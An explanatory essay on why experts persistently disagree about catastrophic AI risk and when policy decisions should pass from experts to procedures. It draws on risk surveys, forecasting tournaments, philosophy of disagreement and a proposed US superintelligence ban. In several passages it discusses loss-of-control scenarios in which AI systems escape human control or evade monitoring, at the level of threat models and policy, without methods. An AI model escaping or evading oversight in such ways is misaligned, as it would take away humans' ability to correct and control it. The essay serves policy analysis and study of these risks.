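# Persistent factual disagreement about catastrophic AI risk, and when decisions should pass from experts to procedures

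## What is the choice between expert judgement and procedure?

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Experts disagree about how large that chance is. In May 2023 many prominent AI scientists signed a one-sentence statement placing the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority (quoted in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 2025). *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) still describes some experts who find human extinction plausible and others who find it implausible, either because they think AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or because they think monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

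Governments still have to decide what AI companies may build. They can rely on experts, or they can use a procedure. A procedure is a rule for reaching a binding decision without requiring anyone to agree on the facts first, such as a vote, a statute or a court ruling. Relying on experts is easy to defend while they agree, and much harder when their answers support opposite policies.

### What the risk is, and why its size matters

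Much of the debate concerns loss of control. Bengio and colleagues use the term for scenarios in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, the systems would need abilities that could undermine human control and a tendency to use them that way, and people would have to deploy them where they have the access to do harm.

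"Catastrophic" has no agreed threshold, so a high probability from one study may not conflict with a low one from another. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, quotes the wording "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" from one of the largest surveys of AI researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, set the threshold at a disaster that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study in which 272 experts rated risks over three rounds, set it far lower, giving more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as examples. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, a loss of $100 billion counts only as a "major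 harm event", a category that starts at 50 deaths.

Some of the gap remains when everyone answers the same question. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 forecasters and specialists who disagreed about AI and asked them for the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group put it at 20%, more than 160 times the sceptical group's 0.12%. Company heads also give estimates, usually with looser definitions. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, said in 2025 that there was a 1 in 4 chance of things going "really, really badly", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

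The economist Charles Jones has worked out how far policy depends on such numbers. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value that United States agencies place on an average American life, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head. How much a society should actually spend then depends on three quantities:

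s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here s is the share of national income spent on reducing the risk, δ is the risk, and V is the value of a person's remaining life, about 180 times a year's consumption. The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. In Jones's baseline case, spending can remove half of a 1% risk that would materialise in about ten years, and the best level of spending is 15.8% of national income. If the risk is 0.5% instead, the best level is 8.3%. In some cases where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it, the best level is zero.

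With the model's other baseline values unchanged, justified spending falls to zero when the risk is about 0.3%. The sceptical forecasters' estimate of 0.12% is below that threshold, and the concerned forecasters' 20% is far above it. The comparison is rough because the forecasts run to 2100, while Jones's model covers a risk within about a decade, and the assumed effectiveness of spending is close to a guess. Still, two people who value lives identically could use this model and reach opposite conclusions about policy only because they started with different estimates of the risk.

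A government that acts too early on AI risk may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of evidence from models up to mid-2025, found only "weak plausibility" for loss-of-control scenarios. It still recommends better concepts and measurement, to guard against both overreaction and inaction.

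### A proposal to halt training

Suppose a government is considering a "halt proposal", which would bar any developer from training an AI system above a set capability level until the developer has shown that the system will be safe. Training is the computing process through which a system acquires its abilities.

The rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, so training stops if nobody can show whether a system is safe. Someone still has to set the capability level, define what counts as safe, and judge whether a developer's evidence is good enough. The rule also delays whatever the halted systems would have contributed to medicine or research. People who think catastrophe is a real prospect may consider that delay a small loss, but those who think the danger is imaginary will see no benefit in it.

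Legislators in the United States have proposed something close to it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026 in September, amid calls from industry and government for a pause on the most advanced development, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The House version covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Developers could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. After that, companies would need government authorisation to develop them and approval before deploying them, as Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* explains. The bill would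 also permanently ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities across most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity.

The bill only partly matches the halt proposal. Its threshold is based mainly on the amount of computing, which is easier to measure than capability, and its initial pause ends when the department is ready, regardless of what any developer has shown. Both versions of the bill were still in committee when The Standard and Tom's Guide described them. Critics object that the country would lose its competitive position if development slowed. For now, the main federal arrangement is an accord that six technology executives signed with President Trump in September 2026, and AP describes it as largely voluntary.

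### Advice and authority

Deference means adopting someone else's judgement in place of one's own because that person is better placed to know. For example, a minister with no settled view on AI risk defers to a scientific adviser by adopting the adviser's estimate. But the adviser has no power over the minister, who may consider the advice carefully and still act differently.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* describes this difference as one between theoretical and practical authority. A theoretical authority is an expert, whose advice a layperson is free to accept or reject. A practical authority can impose duties, and most theorists hold that people under it must obey even when they doubt the merits of a command.

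Peter (2019), in *Legitimate Political Authority and Expertise*, uses an example from the philosopher Stephen Darwall in which a financial expert tells a client how best to save for retirement. The client would be foolish to ignore the expert but has no duty to obey, even if the expert phrases the advice as an order. Peter contrasts this with traffic. Drivers are safe only if they all keep to the same side of the road, and they may fail to do so if each chooses separately. Once an authority has named a side, each driver has a duty to use it, even though the other side would have worked equally well. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's term for such a reason is "pre-emptive", because it replaces the drivers' own reasoning about which side to take, whereas advice would only be one more thing to weigh.

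In AI, the distinction separates expert reports from laws. Over 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, and a developer who disagrees with it may carry on training. A statute that enacted the halt proposal would forbid that training. Obeying it would not require deference to the experts, so the developer could think the danger absurd and still have to comply.

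Peter quotes the philosopher David Estlund's question to experts who want to move from advising to ruling: "You may be correct, but what makes you boss?" Philosophers dispute whether expertise can ever be part of the answer, but they largely agree that knowing more is not enough by itself.

### Legitimacy and correctness

Legitimacy, in the normative sense that matters for the halt proposal, makes a decision rightly binding even on those who think it mistaken. Social scientists often use the word descriptively instead. For the sociologist Max Weber, a regime was legitimate if its members believed in its right to rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes this descriptive sense from the normative one, which concerns whether power or authority is justified. An opinion poll showing that most citizens accept a halt would therefore not establish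 that the halt rightly binds the developers who reject it.

A decision can be legitimate and still be wrong. A legislature might debate the halt proposal and vote it down by the proper rules, after which a system that the proposal would have stopped escapes control. The vote would be a disastrous mistake, but the legislature had the right to make the decision. An engineer at a power company who foresaw the same disaster and prevented it by cutting the electricity to a data centre would be right about the danger, but would have no standing to decide for everyone else. Political philosophers draw a similar distinction between legitimacy and justice. John Rawls held that institutions can be legitimate though unjust, and Philip Pettit argues that even a just social order is illegitimate if the state imposes it in the wrong way.

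The gap is especially clear when a question has a right answer that does not depend on how anyone decides it. Whether a particular AI system would escape control depends on the system and its surroundings, not on what a majority believes. But a procedure can settle how people will act while they still disagree. Peter gives the example of two people in conflict who do not know which of them, if either, is right. They can appoint an arbitrator and hold each other to the result without either believing that the arbitrator has found the truth.

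This does not mean that a legitimate body may ignore the facts. In later work, Peter considers a democratically elected government that fails to do what is needed to protect its population from climate change, and argues that legitimacy depends on more than respect for the citizens' will.

### Who decides in each procedure

Almost any rule that yields a result counts as a procedure. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) names voting, deliberation and sortition, which is selection by lot, as procedures that can be democratic if people carry them out properly, and offers a knockout bowling tournament as one that is much less so. The main candidates for a decision such as the halt proposal are these:

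| Procedure | Who decides | What would happen to the halt proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | All eligible voters, in a referendum | Voters accept or reject it, and the larger side wins |
| Elected legislature | Representatives whom voters can later remove | Members debate and amend a bill, then pass or defeat it |
| Court | Judges, in some cases with a jury | Judges rule on a dispute that someone brings, such as whether a developer has met a legal duty of safety |
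| Independent agency | Appointed officials, often specialists, within powers that a statute gives them | Officials set the capability level and judge each developer's evidence |
| Citizens' panel | Residents whom the organisers choose by lot | Members hear evidence, deliberate and usually recommend; they decide only if the law gives them that power |

The agency doesn't fit neatly into a division between experts and procedures. Its staff may know as much as any scientific adviser, but a developer has to obey them because a statute gives them authority, which is their answer to Estlund's question. Without the statute, they could only advise, even with the same knowledge.

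### Most real arrangements mix the two

The American bill has this structure. Members of Congress would vote on whether to have a pause, then leave the technical rules to the new department, whose secretary would adjust the computing threshold every year. A legislature that delegates in this way can disagree about how dangerous a given system is, as long as it agrees on who will judge. The factual dispute then continues inside the department, so the choice of secretary may matter as much as the wording of the act.

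Citizens' panels start with a procedure and add expert knowledge. Ter-Minassian (2025), in *Democratizing AI Governance*, describes the French Citizens' Convention on Climate, which began in 2019. The organisers drew 150 people by lot to reflect the French population in age, education, place of residence and other respects. Over seven sessions the members learned about climate policy from technical and legal experts and produced 149 proposals. Some members felt that the experts were steering them, particularly when expert advice ran against what the citizens wanted. The President had promised to pass the proposals on "without a filter", but the government's 2021 law, which drew on them, weakened several of the most important. The panel was advisory, and the government and parliament kept the power to decide.

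Brazil drafted a unified AI law without a panel. According to Ter-Minassian, a commission spent 240 days drafting it through meetings, seminars and public hearings, a Senate committee worked 85 amendments into the bill, and senators passed it in December 2024. Specialists and members of the public could speak at the hearings, but it is unclear how much the public's contributions changed the text.

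Experts take part in nearly all arrangements like these, but they don't always have the last word. Three questions bear on whether they should have it on the halt proposal. The first is what kind of disagreement divides the people who put the risk at 20% from those who put it at 0.12%. They may read the facts differently, want different things, or not have finished arguing. The second is whether that kind of disagreement weakens the experts' claim to decide, when each camp includes people with real knowledge of the subject. The third is what should take over from the experts if it does.

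## How does a factual disagreement that survives deliberation differ from a practical one?

Suppose Ines and Omar sit on a parliamentary committee that has to vote on the halt proposal. Ines supports it and Omar opposes it. The committee needs to know why they disagree, and it can't tell from their votes. If they haven't finished arguing, a longer hearing might lead them to agree. If they have heard all the evidence and still read it differently, more hearings will change little. If they agree about the danger but want different things, more evidence about the danger is irrelevant to their disagreement.

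### Three disputes and how to tell them apart

Deliberation is incomplete when it ends in disagreement only because time, evidence or willingness to engage ran out. Ines may have seen a developer's test results that Omar has not, or the chair may have closed the hearing before he could answer her main argument. To test for this, the chair could supply whatever was missing and see whether they disagree less. A quicker check is to ask each of them to name an argument the other has not answered or a result they are still waiting for. If either can, they have not finished. A finished debate can also reopen when new AI systems provide new evidence.

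A persistent factual disagreement is about a non-moral matter of fact and remains after the parties have shared their evidence and answered each other's arguments. To test whether Omar and Ines are divided by their estimates of the risk, we can ask each how they would vote if they accepted the other's estimate. If both would change sides, their disagreement comes from the estimates.

A practical disagreement would remain even if both sides agreed on the facts, because their values, interests or priorities differ. Both might put the risk at 1%, and Omar might still vote against a halt because he gives little weight to people not yet born, or because the largest employer in his constituency builds data centres. No new finding about AI would change his vote unless it bore on those concerns.

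One question is rarely enough to tell a factual disagreement from a practical one. If Omar says he would oppose the halt even if the risk were 20%, he may still be disagreeing about facts rather than values, because he may believe that foreign developers would keep training and the halt would not reduce the danger. In Jones's model of spending on AI risk, the size of the risk and the effectiveness of spending are separate quantities, and people can disagree about either one. So the questioner has to keep granting factual claims, one at a time, until Omar changes his vote or has no more facts to dispute. If he still opposes the halt then, the remaining disagreement is practical.

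People also misreport their reasons. Kappel (2017), in *Fact-dependent policy disagreements and political legitimacy*, points out that someone may sincerely but wrongly believe a dispute is about facts, and that presenting it as factual can bring a strategic advantage. A company that would lose money under a halt will probably persuade more people by disputing the danger than by defending its profits. Past behaviour is therefore a useful check on stated reasons. If a person's estimate of the risk has changed a lot over the years but the policy they support has not, the estimate was probably not their reason for supporting it.

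### The Affirmers and the Deniers

Kappel constructs a case in which only a fact is in dispute. A community has to adopt a single policy for everyone. One large group, the Affirmers, firmly believes a factual proposition P, and another, the Deniers, firmly believes P is false. Everyone agrees that P is vital to the choice. The groups' values don't lead them to rank the policies differently, so they would support the same policy if they agreed about P. They have debated for a long time and seriously tried to exchange evidence and reasons, but neither group has changed its mind. Each also holds what Kappel calls a theory of error, which explains how the other side can seem rational and still be badly wrong.

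For the halt proposal, P might be the claim that a system above the capability level would escape control once a developer released it. Affirmers might think Deniers cannot take seriously anything that has never happened, and Deniers might think Affirmers have spent too long among people who reward alarming scenarios. Someone who explains the disagreement in either way expects it to continue, so another year of it gives them no reason to reconsider.

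Kappel accepts that most real factual disputes also involve values. In one of his examples, a 2014 survey, 35% of Americans held that there was no solid evidence of global climate change. In another, from 2010, 59% of people surveyed in the European Union disagreed that genetically modified food was safe for their families, although Kappel reports that no regulator or scientific study had documented a risk. Values also determine whether a fact matters at all. A libertarian who thinks that no government may ever forbid research needs no opinion on P, because whether P is true could not affect her vote.

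Kappel also counts two people as disagreeing when one is much more confident of a proposition than the other, so the two groups need not hold opposite beliefs. For example, a person who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% and a person who puts it at 0.12% both think it probably won't happen, but the difference between their estimates can be enough to put them on opposite sides of a vote.

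Some philosophers would object that the case is impossible, because fully rational people in such a deadlock would lose confidence and suspend judgement. Kappel sets this objection aside and assumes that people with very different background beliefs can rationally trust different authorities and interpret the same evidence differently. Philosophers have written extensively about whether that assumption is justified.

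### Aumann's theorem

The best-known argument that rational people should converge is a theorem from Aumann (1976), *Agreeing to Disagree*. Two people start with the same "prior", meaning the probabilities they assign before either receives any private information. Each then learns something and arrives at a "posterior", a revised probability. Aumann proved that if their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, the posteriors must be equal. Common knowledge is a demanding condition, because each person must know the other's posterior, know that the other knows theirs, know that the other knows that they know, and so on without end.

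The proof is short. Let A be the event in dispute, p the shared prior, and C the narrowest event that is common knowledge between them. C divides into the separate pieces of information that Ines might have received. Her posterior for A must be the same number, q₁, for every piece, or it would not be common knowledge. So within each piece the probability of A is q₁ times the probability of that piece, and adding the pieces together gives:

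p(A and C) = q₁ × p(C)

The same reasoning applied to Omar, whose posterior is q₂, gives:

p(A and C) = q₂ × p(C)

The left-hand sides are identical, so q₁ = q₂.

Aumann illustrates the result with a coin of unknown bias. Two people start out thinking every bias equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. One gets heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other gets tails and puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many times the other tossed the coin, a single exchange may not be enough, because a figure of 2/3 could come from one toss or from four. But they can keep announcing revised figures, and Aumann's result implies that the figures will eventually match.

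Two people can know each other's estimates and still disagree. Suppose four states of the world are equally likely and a disaster happens in states 1 and 4. Ines can tell only whether the state is in the pair 1 and 2 or the pair 3 and 4. Omar can tell only whether it is state 4. If the true state is 1, Ines puts the chance of disaster at 1/2 and Omar puts it at 1/3, and each knows the other's figure. But Omar can't rule out state 3, and in state 3 Ines would not know whether his figure was 1/3 or 1. Their figures can differ because they are not common knowledge.

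If Ines and Omar have announced their estimates in public and trust each other's honesty, a lack of common knowledge probably doesn't explain their disagreement. Either they started from different priors, or at least one of them has reasoned badly or suspects the other of doing so. Aumann took the assumption of a shared prior from the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann concedes that his theorem might count as evidence against Harsanyi, since people who respect each other's opinions do disagree about probabilities. But he thinks this evidence is inconclusive, because such people may still suspect each other of systematic bias. The psychologist Amos Tversky suggested to him, for example, that people might disregard information they find unpleasant. Kappel's theories of error are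 suspicions of bias like these.

*People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* raises another objection to applying the theorem. It argues that the usual case for a shared prior shows only that rational people reason from the same prior, not that they know what it is.

Economists commonly assume that people's priors differ little. According to Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2006), in *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World*, the usual justification is that people with enough shared experience will end up agreeing. That may be true of weather forecasters, who find out every day whether it rained. Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe, so people who start with different expectations about AI risk have had less chance to correct them.

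### Should the disagreement itself change their minds?

Ines and Omar each know that an intelligent person has studied the same evidence and reached a different answer. Philosophers disagree about how much this should change their views. The debate centres on "epistemic peers", people who are about equally well informed and equally good at judging the question.

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, defends the conciliatory view that peers who disagree should usually move towards each other's opinions. He imagines friends splitting a restaurant bill. One works out in his head that each person owes $43, and another gets $45. They have often done this before, and when they disagreed, each was right equally often. Christensen thinks both should treat the two answers as about equally likely. He would say much the same of two equally successful meteorologists who look at the same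 data and put the chance of rain at 55% and 45%.

In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) argues for a precise version called the equal weight view. Two friends judge a long series of horse races, and neither ever learns who really won. Suppose one of them were entitled to be 70% confident of being right whenever they disagreed. After enough disagreements, she could conclude that she was the better judge, although she had learned only that her friend often disagreed with her. Elga thinks that conclusion is absurd, so he rejects the extra confidence that led to it. He argues that she should instead be as confident as she would have been, before thinking the question through, that she would be right if they disagreed in these circumstances. If she knows that her friend can't think straight in hot weather and the day was hot, she may favour her own answer.

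An answer that seems insane can also give a peer reason to doubt it. If one diner calculates each share of the bill as $28 and another calculates $280, the first may reasonably suspect the second of a mistake. But Elga adds that this reason no longer holds if the second finds $28 just as absurd and each has been right in about half of their past disputes of this kind. A sceptic who finds a 20% risk of AI catastrophe ridiculous should therefore consider that people who estimate 20% may find 0.12% equally ridiculous.

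Ines and Omar could split that difference in more than one way. The simple average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives about 1.7%. Elga notes that his view does not in general amount to simple averaging, so it doesn't settle which figure they should use. The choice matters particularly to Omar, because the simple average would multiply his estimate by more than 80 and only halve that of Ines. The geometric mean would change the odds of each by the same factor, about 14.

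Kelly (2010), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that the equal weight view disregards the evidence. In one of his cases, two peers with the same information assign a hypothesis probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the evidence supports 0.2. The equal weight view tells both to move to 0.5, but Kelly sees no reason why the peer who read the evidence correctly should move as far as the one who misread it. In another case, the evidence supports 0.3, but the peers misjudge it at 0.7 and 0.9. If they split the difference, they arrive at 0.8, which the equal weight view counts as reasonable even though both misjudged the evidence.

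Kelly still thinks people should take their peers' opinions into account. He describes a mathematician whose proof of a conjecture is sound, but every colleague she consults thinks it is unsound. She should still lose some confidence, because people make mistakes that they can't detect themselves. What a person should believe depends on both the original evidence and the evidence of other people's opinions. In the case of 0.8 and 0.2, the reasonable answer is somewhere between 0.2 and 0.5. The opinions of more peers provide more evidence, but only to the extent that the peers formed them independently. A hundred AI researchers who learned their view of the risk from the same few essays would provide much less evidence than a hundred who worked it out alone.

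Kelly seems right that the quality of the evidence must matter. But his view gives Ines and Omar little practical help, because whoever misread the evidence should change their view more, and they disagree about who misread it.

### Can both of them be rational?

A dispute about the "uniqueness thesis" underlies this debate. This is the view that a given body of evidence never permits more than one rational degree of confidence. If it is correct, two people who share all their evidence and still disagree cannot both be fully rational, although nobody may be able to tell which of them has made the error.

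Christensen supports uniqueness with the example of two doctors who share a patient. One theory of the illness is simpler, and another fits the data slightly better. One doctor cares more about simplicity and gives the simpler theory a 65% chance, while his colleague gives it 35%. The simpler theory calls for an excruciating treatment. Christensen thinks it would be wrong for the doctor to order the treatment while admitting that his colleague's figure has just as much support. He thinks the doctor should either move towards her figure or conclude that she has weighed the evidence badly.

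Kelly rejects uniqueness because it implies, in the terms of Aumann's theorem, that there is a single rational prior and that even the slightest departure from it is irrational. If one person's confidence in a hypothesis is 0.7 and another's is slightly lower on the same evidence, Kelly sees no reason to call either of them irrational. Peter (2012), in *Epistemic Foundations of Political Liberalism*, likewise allows a range of reasonable estimates for something like tomorrow's weather.

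These examples make it hard to believe that evidence always fixes one exact number, but they involve only small differences over rain or an abstract hypothesis. They don't establish that the permissible range could include both 0.12% and 20%. A defender of Kappel's assumption would have to show that evidence about AI leaves that much room. Factual disagreement can persist even if it doesn't. If one side is irrational and its errors survive every effort to correct them, the committee still has to vote while the fact is in dispute.

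### When they share too little ground

Elga thinks people can accept the equal weight view and still keep their opinions on many controversial subjects, because they rarely count their opponents as peers. In his example, Ann and Beth are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about whether abortion is permissible. They also disagree about whether human beings have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some dying infants, and how much rights matter in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these other questions, so she doesn't expect Beth to be right about abortion.

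Beth could reply that Ann should set aside the whole cluster of questions and then ask whether she or Beth is more reliable. Elga answers that this would remove so much of Ann's outlook that she would no longer have a definite opinion of Beth. Philosophers call this kind of disagreement "deep" because the parties lack the common ground they would need to judge each other's reliability. By contrast, two people who disagree about one multiplication problem can still check each other's record on others.

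The same could happen in a dispute over P. Ines and Omar may also disagree about whether present training methods can produce a system capable of escaping control, whether such a system would have any tendency to try, and whether its developers would notice. To find out how deep the dispute goes, the chair could ask them for a crux, a question whose answer would change their view, and for someone whose judgement on it they would both trust. If they can name both, the committee can investigate that question. If they cannot, each may regard the other as clever and honest but unreliable on the whole subject. On Elga's view, they should still give each other's opinions considerable weight if they disagree about only part of the cluster.

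Rawls offered a less personal explanation of why careful people disagree, which he called the burdens of judgment. *The Why and How of Reasonable Disagreement* (Vallier, 2017) lists six. Evidence is often conflicting and complex. People who agree on which considerations are relevant may weigh them differently, as the two doctors did. Many concepts, surely including "control" over an AI system, are vague and run into hard cases. A person's whole experience of life also affects how they assess evidence. The other two burdens concern values. Moral considerations often fall on both sides of a question, and no set of institutions can promote every value at once.

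The first four can therefore sustain a factual dispute among people who want the same things. Vallier cites economists' models of social insurance, some of which predict that it will seriously damage growth and others that it will do little damage. He contrasts this with the belief that vaccines cause autism, which he thinks no informed and reflective person can hold for long after seeing the evidence. Whether someone clings to a belief is therefore a poor guide to whether the belief is reasonable. By Kappel's rough standard, which both Affirmers and Deniers could meet, a belief is reasonable if the person has made a sincere effort to find the truth, has not ignored readily available evidence, has responded to what they found, and has made no obvious mistakes.

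Peter uses the burdens of judgment to explain why a society should take disagreement seriously even after full deliberation. As Edenberg (2025) describes the reasoning in *Disagreement, Public Reason, and Epistemic Abstinence*, people form beliefs in ways they can't fully see, so even an honest attempt to explain a belief may leave out part of what supports it. This complicates the first of the tests for Ines and Omar. A safety engineer's sense that something is wrong with a system may rest on years of experience that she can't put into words. So when a disagreement looks persistent, the deliberation may still be incomplete, with nobody able to finish it.

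Edenberg also warns against applying conclusions about peer disagreement to politics. What a person should believe after meeting an opponent is a separate question from how she should treat him or how a society should manage the disagreement. Even if Omar ought to raise his estimate to 2%, it doesn't follow that the committee may act as though he had.

### Facts and goals together

People can agree or disagree about the facts, and they can agree or disagree about their goals. Putting the two together gives four situations, each of which leaves the committee with a different job:

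| | Ines and Omar share their goals | Their goals differ |
|---|---|---|
| They agree on the facts | Little is left to dispute, and specialists can work out which capability level serves the goals best | They accept the same risk and have to bargain or vote over how much progress to give up for safety |
| They disagree on the facts | They would vote alike if they agreed about the risk, so they have to judge which estimate to act on | Settling the risk would not settle the vote, and a bargain over goals would leave them disputing how much safety it buys |

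The Affirmers and Deniers belong in the bottom left. For them, Kappel can define the correct policy as the one both groups would rank highest if they believed the truth about P. This definition depends on their shared preferences, but given those preferences, only the truth about P determines which policy is correct. If the committee chooses the other policy, it has made a mistake by the standards of all its members.

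There is no such standard in the top-right case. Ines and Omar might both understand the risk perfectly and still want different policies, and no further fact about AI would show that either was mistaken. A vote there weighs competing preferences. In the bottom-left case, a vote pools the members' estimates of something that is true or false however they vote, so the committee has reason to care whether its members estimate it well.

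Compromise also works differently in the two cases. People with different goals can each give something up and still get part of what they wanted. But suppose Ines and Omar share their goals but disagree about the danger, and they settle on a capability level halfway between their proposals. If Ines is right, the level may be too high to prevent a catastrophe, and if Omar is right, it holds back useful research unnecessarily.

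### Does the amount of evidence needed depend on values?

The grid depends on the assumption that people can separate what they believe from what they care about, which the argument from inductive risk challenges. Evidence rarely rules out all error, so anyone who accepts a scientific claim has to decide that the evidence is good enough. How good it needs to be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong, which is a value judgment.

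Take two scientists at an agency that enforces the halt. Both have studied a new system and put the chance of catastrophe at 1%. If a halt would remove the whole risk, it is worth imposing when

p × L > C

where p is the probability of catastrophe, L is how bad the catastrophe would be, and C is the cost of halting. One scientist thinks the catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as the halt, so she would stop the system at any risk above 0.1%. The other thinks it would be 20 times as bad and would stop it only above 5%. Asked whether the system is safe, she says no and he says yes. Their minister would take this for a dispute between experts about the facts, when they agree on the only fact in question.

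Asking the scientists for probabilities and leaving the threshold to someone else would expose the misunderstanding in this example, but values can affect the probabilities too. Before the scientists reach a figure, they have to decide which tests to rely on, when to stop testing, and whether an ambiguous episode counts as an attempt to escape. Each decision can lead to a missed warning or a false alarm. A scientist who dreads a missed warning may count the ambiguous episode, while one who worries more about false alarms may leave it out, and their estimates will then differ partly because they fear different errors.

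This is a serious objection to any claim that experts can supply facts entirely free of values, but it is less damaging to the distinction between factual and practical disagreement. How much people fear losing control of a system may affect their decision to announce that it would escape, but not whether it would. The objection also cannot explain why the Affirmers and Deniers disagree about P, because they weigh the possible mistakes in the same way and so would demand the same amount of evidence.

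Real scientists also need to check whether their choices about what to count explain the gap between their risk estimates. Each can recalculate the risk using the other's choices. If the two figures then match, the choices caused the gap, and the scientists can say whether they made them for accuracy or out of caution. If a large gap remains, differences over caution in those choices don't explain all of it.

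Scoring forecasts could also help keep caution out of the probabilities. The Brier score, which Christensen mentions as a standard way to grade weather forecasters, is the average squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, counting 1 for an event that occurs and 0 for one that does not. To get the best expected score, a forecaster should announce the probability she believes, however much she fears the outcome. Scientists could use the score for short-term questions about AI, such as whether a system will pass a particular test by the end of the year. But no one could score a forecast of human extinction after the event, so keeping fear out of that forecast depends on the scientists' own honesty and on other people's scrutiny of their choices.

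## Is the disagreement about catastrophic AI risk of this kind?

A survey can show that experts disagree about AI risk, but not whether they would still disagree after hearing each other's arguments. Researchers have to let people argue and then ask them again to learn that. The Forecasting Research Institute has done this twice, first in a large tournament in 2022 and then with a smaller group in 2023.

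### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran in four stages from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants considered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Some were specialists in these subjects. Others were "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions, mostly about geopolitics. The participants worked together, and the organisers gave them incentives to forecast accurately and to argue persuasively.

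Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, argues in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that people who debate policy on these risks already rely on forecasts but rarely state them. He says the purpose was to make the numbers explicit.

The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that neither group persuaded the other much, although the two often agreed about what AI would be able to do in the short term.

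The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that the debate had been too short. He thought many participants had probably never met the arguments about extinction before, and that a couple of months of discussion alongside a dozen other questions might not be enough for even a clever person to absorb them. If he was right, the tournament's deliberation was incomplete.

### Eight weeks on one subject

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again, this time on AI alone. It used an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The peer-reviewed journal *Risk Analysis* published the study in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

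The organisers chose the 22 participants because they disagreed. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters and the other two were specialists. The 11 concerned participants were all specialists. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, had recommended some of them. Others came through the wider effective altruism community, whose members have long worked on AI risk. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31.

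Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The definition leaves out a permanent loss of control in which most people survive and the economy keeps running. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary otherwise shared the concerned group's views but thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general. A broader question might therefore have produced a different gap between the two groups' estimates.

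The median concerned participant began at 25% and finished at 20%. The median sceptic began at 0.10% and finished at 0.12%. The gap shrank by about a fifth in percentage points, but the arguments didn't cause all of that change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they had done so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

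Rosenberg and colleagues also checked whether the groups understood each other. Each could summarise the other's arguments well, during the project and in later surveys, and participants had put in 25 to 100 hours. The researchers call this "moderate evidence" against explanations like Alexander's. That seems about right, because people can understand an argument well enough to summarise it and still need more time to decide whether they believe it.

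### What would change their minds

The participants then looked for cruxes, which in this study were mostly questions whose answers would be known by 2030. For each candidate, they estimated how likely the answer was to be yes and how likely a catastrophe would be given each answer.

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%. She thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, her estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, her estimate will rise to 29.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two figures have to average out to what she believes now:

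0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

If her possible later estimates averaged 15%, she would be expecting to become less worried, and should lower her estimate today. In the matching example, a sceptic starts at 1%. A different event with the same 20% chance would move him to 3.37% if it happened and to 0.41% if it didn't. Even more than tripling his estimate would leave him far below hers. At least half of each group had a question about as informative as these, or more so. The researchers estimate that questions this informative provide 5–10% of the information an oracle would provide by revealing whether AI causes a catastrophe.

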